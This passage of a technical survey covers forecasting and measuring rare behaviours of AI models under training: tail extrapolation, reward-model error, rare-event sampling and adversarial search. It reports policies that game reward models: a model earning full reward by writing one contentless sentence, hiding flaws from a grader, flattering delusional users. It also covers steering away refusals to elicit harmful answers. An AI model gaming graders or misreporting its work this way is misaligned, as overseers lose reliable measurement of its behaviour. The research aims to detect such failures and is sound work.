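Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically separate several reasons the line can be wrong even with a shared distribution. One is noise, since a line through ten scores depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. With the usual way of assigning each score its place in the ranking, this noise makes the line too steep on average and the forecast too high. That would explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

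Another source of error is curvature. Maxima of normal draws converge to a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of a normal distribution is not a straight line on this scale. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through these two points puts the level for one in 100,000 at 4.62, but the correct level is 4.26. A tail heavier than exponential bends the other way, so the forecast is too low.

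The most serious error comes from kinds of query that are too rare to appear in the test. In the worked example, suppose one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that produces the behaviour 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of them. The forecast for a million queries is still 0.26, but about ten of those queries will each have a 90% chance of producing the behaviour. No curve fitted to the ordinary queries could reveal this, however well it fits.

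Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in the same direction on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050. Jones and colleagues' queries were probably more alike than real users' messages, because all the queries on a topic came from one instruction. A forecast that is accurate for machine-written queries may therefore be too low for real ones.

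### The optimiser's curse

Reward models also have extreme errors. An optimiser searches for the highest proxy reward, and part of any very high score is usually error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in decision-making. Suppose a decision-maker has an estimate of the value of each option, and every estimate is right on average. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is really best. Then

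estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of A − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than B, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than A. The last difference is zero on average, so the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average, or at best correct. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this proof. If three options are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Errors that the options share cause less bias, because adding the same amount to every estimate does not change which option is chosen.

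The optimiser's curse means that the selected output tends to fall short of its estimated reward, but this does not by itself make it a bad choice. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, as Wen and colleagues considered, and gold reward and error each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, best-of-1,000 selects an output with a proxy reward of about 4.6 and a gold reward of about 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the gold reward still grows with the number of samples. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse by combining each estimate with prior expectations, which here means halving every score.

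### Errors that depend on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula, which also covers errors that depend on gold reward. If gold reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, each additional unit of proxy reward brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

units of gold reward at high scores. They state the result for a greater than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that condition, normally distributed errors can be harmful. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so selecting for proxy reward steadily lowers gold reward. In such a case, worse outputs tend to have larger errors in their favour, as when a reward model overrates padding.

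### Selecting on a heavy-tailed error

If the error is heavy-tailed, selecting outputs by proxy reward can stop improving gold reward, even when the error is independent of gold reward. Suppose gold reward is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Gold reward then exceeds 5 in about one in 3.5 million outputs, while the error exceeds 5 in one in 125. A very high proxy reward therefore almost always comes from a large error.

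In a numerical calculation, the average gold reward is about 1.3 among the top 10% of outputs by proxy reward, compared with 0 without selection. It falls to about 1.1 among the top 3%, 0.3 among the top 0.1% and 0.03 among the top one in a million. A tester who selected no harder than the top 10% would see the gain but miss the decline.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. When gold reward lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, average gold reward first rises as selection tightens, then falls back to its starting value. As a rough guide for this case, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward over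 all outputs. For ρ = 0.99, that is the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, much higher than any of the reward models discussed earlier achieved.

If gold reward has the heavier tail, the proxy instead becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring outputs. A developer therefore needs to compare the two tails, but can't observe either directly without gold labels on extreme outputs.

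El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple content recommender. The proxy assumed that users' tastes were harder to sway than they were. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, proxy and gold reward had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy reward had a gold reward of 986, while the highest gold reward available was 56,539.

### A large reward for almost no KL

A KL penalty is meant to limit such damage by keeping the policy close to the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy. In that case, for any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

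Their proof constructs such a policy by making outputs with a proxy reward above t more common, so that they appear with probability c/t, where c is a constant. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / starting probability of exceeding t ).

Suppose c = 10 and the starting probability of an extreme output is 1/t³. For t = 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. For t = 1,000,000, the reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became.

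Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting one, so its gold reward hardly changes if gold reward has a light tail. In the exponential tilt, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section does not exist. Real language models have a limited output length, which means their reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed if it behaves that way over the range that matters.

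The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example with t = 1,000, even an RL run as large as R1-Zero's would be very unlikely to sample one of the extreme outputs from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow during training.

They also prove that the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that gold reward and error are independent, both have light tails, and gold reward has no upper limit.

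The error must be independent of the gold reward here. Suppose gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except on mediocre outputs, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1. On those, its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of gold reward. Yet when the proxy threshold is high enough, nearly every selected output is mediocre with a large error, so the average gold reward cannot rise much above 1.

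### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the tail of Starling's scores could have been either light or heavy.

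They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of the Llama model's outputs would give the same KL divergence and raise the average reward far more. They found no sign in this search of the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem describes.

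A sample of 16,000 texts can't show what rewards one-in-a-million texts would get, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had already seen gold reward fall under optimisation, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. If so, checking the reward model's tail would not have predicted the fall.

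Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a power and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model to provide the gold reward. With powers of 6, 8 and 10, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

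This transformation keeps the order of the scores, so the original and transformed reward models would have the same ranking accuracy and make the same best-of-n selections. Neither test would detect a difference that decided the result of RL.

Zhang and colleagues obtained more stable results by replacing KL with a higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalises very large importance weights more heavily. At order 2, this divergence is the logarithm of the average importance weight over the trained policy's outputs, so it is closely related to the χ² penalty of Huang and colleagues. However, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so it can be a stronger penalty at the same β, which may account for part of the improvement.

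The tail of a reward distribution also depends on which outputs the tester samples. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that search directly for token sequences with abnormally high scores, and these sequences can be nonsense. A reward model can have a light tail on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to text that only an optimiser would produce.

### More draws from a different distribution

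Extrapolation is most reliable when deployment only adds more draws from the distribution already tested, with the same model and the same kinds of queries. It can forecast the highest proxy reward that best-of-n will find, since this is the maximum over n draws from one policy. The gold reward of the winning output is harder to forecast, because the relation between the two rewards may change beyond the labelled data, as it did in the example with the power-law error.

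RL changes the policy, and with it every elicitation probability. In the fitted line, n counts queries to one fixed model, so no value of n represents 1,000 steps of training. In the worked example, the forecast would be that the worst of 100,000 queries produces the behaviour 13% of the time. If training rewards the behaviour, an average query might produce it more than 13% of the time, as happened with cheating in one of the Countdown-Code models.

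A small KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily close in KL and still differ by any amount when the deployment is large enough. They also tested a shift in the queries with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a secret password. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

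Training can move a model's tail a long way. In the same study, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model to make the forecast accurate, letting each risk score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training without that restriction also made the forecast much more accurate, but it raised the highest probability of a leak from 0.11 to over 0.5.

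A developer could instead refit the line at every checkpoint. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar for deployed models, where monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities would show how close a model is to a failure. During RL, each forecast would cover only samples from the current policy, and the developer would have to name the behaviour in advance. The probabilities are also hard to measure. If a query produces the behaviour once in a million outputs, the developer would have to sample a million outputs on average to see it once, and fitting the line requires ten such measurements.

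## How can a behaviour too rare to sample be measured?

Forecasts of training often require the probability of an exploit or harmful answer under the current policy. If that probability is one in a million, estimating it by plain sampling takes a very large number of samples. Statisticians have developed methods that need fewer samples, which produce the rare behaviour on purpose and then correct the estimate for having done so.

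### Zero events in N draws

If a behaviour has probability p, a tester who draws N outputs sees none of it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N.

If none of 10,000 sampled outputs shows the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate is 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A behaviour with a rate just under that would still appear about 1,600 times in an RL run of 5.3 million outputs, the size of R1-Zero's. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million outputs without the behaviour, and a person or an automated grader has to check each one.

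Estimating the behaviour's probability, p, takes even more samples than bounding it. The relative standard error of a plain estimate from N outputs is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that means sampling 100 million outputs on average.

### Make it common, then correct

The tester can instead sample from an altered model, called the *proposal*, that shows the behaviour more often. Let π₀ be the model under test, q the proposal, and h(y) a judge's verdict, which is 1 if output y shows the behaviour and 0 if not. With N outputs from q, the estimate is

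(1/N) · Σ [π₀(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ).

This is importance sampling again, but where the earlier section used samples from the starting model to estimate the behaviour of a trained one, this method uses samples from a deliberately altered model, q, to estimate how often the unaltered model, π₀, shows the behaviour. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every example of the behaviour that π₀ can.

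Suppose the behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000, and the proposal makes every output that shows it 10,000 times as likely. The behaviour then appears in 10% of the proposal's outputs, and each of these has a weight of 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 100 that show the behaviour, which gives an estimate of about one in 100,000 with a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need 11 million outputs for the same precision.

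The ideal proposal is π₀ restricted to the outputs that show the behaviour. Every weight then equals p, so a single output would be enough to measure p. But calculating that weight requires knowing p, and the obvious way to draw from the ideal proposal is to sample π₀ until the behaviour appears. Practical methods try to approximate this proposal with less computation.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

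Angell, Singhal and colleagues built such a method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round the training, and a judge model scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

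| Model | One answer, no randomness | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

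To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues used *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. They averaged the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones separately, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation along that direction makes the model refuse less often.

A strongly steered model shows the behaviour often but writes unlike the original, so its weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues used two adjustments to bring it closer:

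- Mixing blends the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models. If the original has a share α in the blend, the weight for one token cannot exceed 1/α.
- Switching lets the steered model write only the first few tokens, and the original model finishes the answer. The later tokens then have no effect on the weight.

The researchers chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point together. They drew outputs from many random settings, then used importance weights to estimate which setting had the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. They did this on a tenth of the requests and used the chosen setting for all of them.

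With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent but leading questions, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

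The comparison leaves out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but some published estimates are below one in a billion, and nobody has checked those. The method also requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

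### A new wording, a new probability

Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the optimiser's curse), but the researchers confirmed much of the effect by plain sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewrites. Some rewrites had dropped part of the request, so wording alone may not explain the whole difference.

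The researchers also used these estimates to forecast risk on unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 39% chance that a sample of 500 queries includes at least one of them. This calculation uses the observed shares and doesn't fit a tail, unlike the straight-line forecasts of Jones and colleagues, so it gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest one tested.

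Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, and with 25 rewrites per request, almost every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, whose risk is easier to predict than that of new requests.

### Rare inputs to a fixed model

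Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a related problem in which the randomness comes from the input. They define *low probability estimation* as estimating how often a model's output has a property too rare for plain sampling to measure, when the inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. Their model always outputs its most likely next token, and they estimate how often that token is a particular one.

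The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random code tokens or random Spanish tokens. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running the model 4.3 billion times.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples each input position separately, making a token more likely the more it raises the target's score (its logit) on average. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

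The other two methods need no input that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target, and it is correct only if the part and the remainder are independent.

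The table shows average losses, where lower is better. The loss for one target is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution of score gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
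| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk gained an advantage as the models grew. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation methods because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

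### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Adaptive splitting* replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If s measures how close a sample is to the event, and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of s that end at the event itself, then

P(event) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) · …

At each level, the method discards the samples below it, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level. If 10% of samples pass each level, nine levels would reach a one-in-a-billion event.

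*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the final activations of Wu and Hilton's models. Small random moves are easier to make there than in text, because text has no halfway point between two words. The paper defines s as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The starting samples come from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations, and that distribution's gradient guides the moves.

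They also propose a new way to score estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu's loss for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss, once the losses are rescaled for rarity. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss is the same as Wu and Hilton's, and a tenfold underestimate gives 4.8 times the loss of a tenfold overestimate.

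The best method depended on α. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised almost equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombined activations beat splitting because they tend to overestimate. A developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an exploit may therefore reasonably prefer recombined activations, even though they are less accurate. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

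Splitting has its own source of bias, since the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail and an extreme activation may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu found that results varied much less between repeated runs on the same token than errors varied between tokens, so repeating a run would not reveal most of the error. The rarest reference probabilities are also uncertain by about 48%, because they come from only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs.

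Splitting can work on text too. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every token from the original model but pause at intervals to group similar partial answers. They copy those in rare groups and drop some from common ones. If a partial answer with a weight of 0.1% gets ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.01%, so the estimate stays right on average.

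The new method's apparent advantage in accuracy over Angell and colleagues' method could be due to chance. On a one-in-80,000 event, the best version's average estimate over 40 runs was off by 1%, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method, but single runs varied so much that these averages have standard errors of about 26% and 47% of the true rate. The best versions of the new method were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

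Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Their best version had errors of 14% to 26%, while Angell and colleagues' method had errors of 31% to 129%. Harmful answers were not very rare, at 0.25% to 3.8%, and plain sampling with the same number of outputs would have had standard errors of about 7% to 28%. In two of the three categories, the steered samples were harmful less often than the original model's, so the steering apparently did not work as intended.

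Testers can use two other methods without access to a model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk over complete outputs and needs only those outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) moves through levels of severity to estimate how often prompts from a reference distribution lead to severe responses.

### A route that the proposal misses

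Suppose a coding model cheats in one output in 10,000. In a tenth of these cases it rewrites the tests, and in the rest it hard-codes the expected answers to the test inputs. A tester steers the model towards rewriting tests until it does so in half its outputs, but the steered model almost never hard-codes answers.

A sample of 1,000 then contains about 500 rewritten tests, each with a weight of 1/50,000. The estimate is one in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 3%, but the true rate is ten times as high. The effective sample size among the hits doesn't reveal the error, because it is at its maximum when the weights are equal. Checking that all the weights average one doesn't reveal it either, since the missing outputs account for only 0.009% of the total.

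Mixing removes this error only in the long run. If the tester draws one output in ten from the original model, a sample of 1,000 outputs still has a 99% chance of missing the second kind of cheating. If the sample includes one such output, its weight of about 10 raises the estimate to 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

Liu and colleagues found a similar error when they reused samples for a broader definition of a toxic story. Using samples from Angell and colleagues' method, they had estimated the original event's probability to within 3%. Their estimate for the broader definition was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on stories that met the narrower one.

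In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well proposals represent a model's real failures. They drew a billion short answers from a small Qwen model and searched them for simple behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese characters. This gave them real examples for 21 tasks, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then compared these examples with those from steered, prompted and fine-tuned versions of the model.

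No method both used little compute and reproduced the rare behaviour accurately. In one task, a model asked to explain a phrase swore in about one of every 18,000 answers. When it did, it mostly swore in passing while explaining the phrase. A model prompted to swear abused the user instead, and a steered model wrote nonsense.

The KL divergence from the genuine examples to the prompted ones was about 25 nats. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, reweighting needs about e^KL examples, which here would be some 80 billion examples of swearing, so plain sampling would take far less compute. Fine-tuning on genuine examples reduced the divergence to 3.1 nats and the number of examples needed to about 22, but building that proposal distribution took 3.7 million runs of the model.

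Xun and colleagues found two improvements that take little compute. Combining up to 16 prompts covered more of the genuine examples than the best single prompt did, and blending with the original model or switching back to it made every method they tried it on more faithful. All methods did worse on two behaviours that were more complicated, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because divergence adds up over an answer. An agent's work on a coding task can be much longer than that.

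### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge's false positives can also far outnumber the real cases of a rare behaviour. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, and the judge catches every case but also flags one ordinary output in 1,000. It then flags 0.101% of outputs, about a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of its flags are wrong. A better sampling method cannot correct this, because it only improves the estimate of how often the judge flags an output.

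When samples come from a proposal, the same judge can make the estimate far too high. If the proposal shows the behaviour half the time, each genuine case has a weight of 1/50,000, but each ordinary output has a weight of about 2. In a sample of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the judge flags no ordinary output, and the estimate is then close to the truth. A single false flag adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate. A tester should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights by hand.

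False negatives usually distort the estimate less. A judge that misses 20% of cases at random makes the estimate 20% too low. The error is much worse if the judge misses a whole kind of case, which is a particular danger with exploits because they work by deceiving a grader. If an exploit that deceives the reward model also deceives the judge, its estimated rate will be zero.

### What a present rate tells a forecaster

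These methods measure how often the current policy produces the behaviour, and a forecast of what training will do needs that rate. In the earlier example of policy gradient with two outputs, the worthless output took over in a time roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so a tenfold error in that probability would shift the predicted onset about tenfold. With a KL penalty, the predicted odds of the behaviour would be wrong by the same factor.

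A tester cannot tell from the rate alone whether training will make a behaviour more common, because that also depends on whether the behaviour scores above the policy's average reward. The tester can check this by using the reward model to score examples from the proposal distribution, but only if those examples resemble the ones the policy would produce itself.

The choice of prompt also matters more for training than for a single measurement, because a model can learn an exploit on one prompt during RL and then use it on others. A developer should therefore look for the training prompts that elicit the behaviour most often before trying to estimate its average rate precisely.

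Wu and Hilton suggest estimating a model's catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything it might meet after deployment. This would account for a change in the inputs, but not for the changes RL makes to the model's weights.

A developer can reuse one set of judged outputs from the proposal throughout training by replacing π₀(y) in the importance sampling formula with each new checkpoint's probability of the same output. This tracks the behaviour without new samples or judgements. However, the estimate will leave out any version of the exploit that the proposal never produced, so the developer still needs to examine fresh outputs from the checkpoint.

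## Does adversarial search find the failures that training will find?

Adversarial evaluation can find failures that nobody has named, whereas the sampling methods in the previous section require the tester to name a behaviour before measuring it. The tester runs an optimiser before the real training starts and examines what it finds. One bad output with a high score proves that a grader has a flaw, but it is harder to know whether training will find the same flaw.

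The table lists four kinds of search, from the least to the most like training.

| Search | What it changes | What guides it | How it differs from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations chosen in advance | An existing output | The tester's guesses | The grader's scores do not steer it |
| Token search | Some tokens in or beside an existing output | The grader's scores or gradients | Its text may be unlike anything a policy writes |
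| Prompt optimisation | The policy's instructions | A language model that reads outputs and scores | The weights stay fixed |
| Attacking policy | A policy's weights | RL | The reward usually differs |

### Strong agents with hidden losses

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated agents that drive a car or keep a humanoid body standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes would still have a 7% chance of seeing no fall.

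Because such failures are rare, a search has few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, to train a network that predicts failure from the starting conditions. Their adversary draws many starting conditions from the usual distribution, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the adversary to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

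The method assumes that early and late agents fail in related ways. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions of past falls, found no failures in one humanoid agent, although the agent could still fall from other positions. These agents failed less as they trained, so their early versions supplied plenty of examples. Reward hacking poses a further problem because an exploit that earns reward becomes more common with training, so the best examples would come from a later model that does not exist yet.

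In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponents did not play Go well, but they won over 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the same trick. KataGo's strong play against normal opponents had not revealed this weakness.

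### Three searches against the same kind of grader

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) make an unusually direct comparison in *Reward Under Attack*. They used perturbations, token search and ordinary RL to study process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They chose the kinds of perturbation in advance, and GPT-4o wrote the perturbations.

The perturbations made the graders look robust to style. Rephrasing a solution, changing its length or reordering a step moved the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logical errors had less consistent effects. Removing the question lowered the scores of one grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by only 0.07 on average.

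For the token search, the researchers used the grader's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions. With a small grader, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised scores on eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search failed against the Qwen grader, where 100 optimised tokens lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44. From these results, a tester would have concluded that the Qwen grader was safer.

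The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by RL against each of these two graders. With the Qwen grader, the proxy reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This grader scores a solution by its worst step, and a sentence without mathematics contains no wrong step. The token search could not have found this exploit, because it could only add text to the flawed solution. The perturbation test came closer to finding it, since a grader whose score barely changes when the question is removed might also give a high score to an answer that ignores the question.

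With the Skywork grader, the proxy reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The token search had shown that this grader was exploitable, but it had mostly found connecting words such as "Therefore", whereas the policy wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning. Rephrasing the policy's solutions cut their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The starting policy averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The perturbation test had found almost no such dependence, but it used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork grader.

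### Exploits written as instructions

Prompt optimisation changes what a model does by rewriting its instructions, so a tester can read what the search has found. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a method called GEPA, which keeps a pool of system prompts. In each round, a model answers a few tasks using one of the prompts, and a stronger language model reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt. The new version joins the pool if it earns more reward on the same tasks.

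They built three environments with known exploits:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward goes to the hinted answer.
- Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, and the reward favours agreement only if a user's history shows uncritical trust in AI.
- The model builds a chain of words and must list possible flaws in it. The grader reads this list, so admitting a flaw can cost reward.

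Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the exploit, and they did so more consistently than the reasoning written by models that had learned to hack through RL. Removing the descriptions reduced hacking and raised the gold reward.

The match with RL is weaker evidence that prompt search can predict what RL will learn. Both methods found exploits that the researchers had built in, so the match does not show that prompt search would find an unknown exploit before RL does. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as RL did. The optimising models also seemed to avoid suggesting hacking, so the researchers told them to look for it. In another variant, the researchers showed the optimiser answers from a model already trained by RL. Because this variant needs those answers, it can help explain an RL run only after the run has finished.

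The search can also miss behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not have to discourage criticism. A tester who read only the prompts would have missed an exploit that was common before training, so it is worth measuring the starting model's behaviour as well. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls to converge, though, so a prompt search is a first check that takes relatively little compute.

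### An attacker that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, assumes that an output is probably bad if the target reward model scores it highly and a second reward model scores it very low. The attacker's reward for output y is

r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y) if r₁(y) > T, and r₁(y) minus a large constant otherwise.

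Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and T is the average r₁ of the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers put both scores on the same scale and tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

Disagreement was informative only when it was large. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 among the starting policy's outputs and −0.70 among the attacker's.

The table compares the attacker with a policy trained normally on the reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. An attack succeeds if the target prefers the worse of two responses. In the first row, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, and the attack's gold score also had to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting policy's average. People judged the responses in the other three rows.

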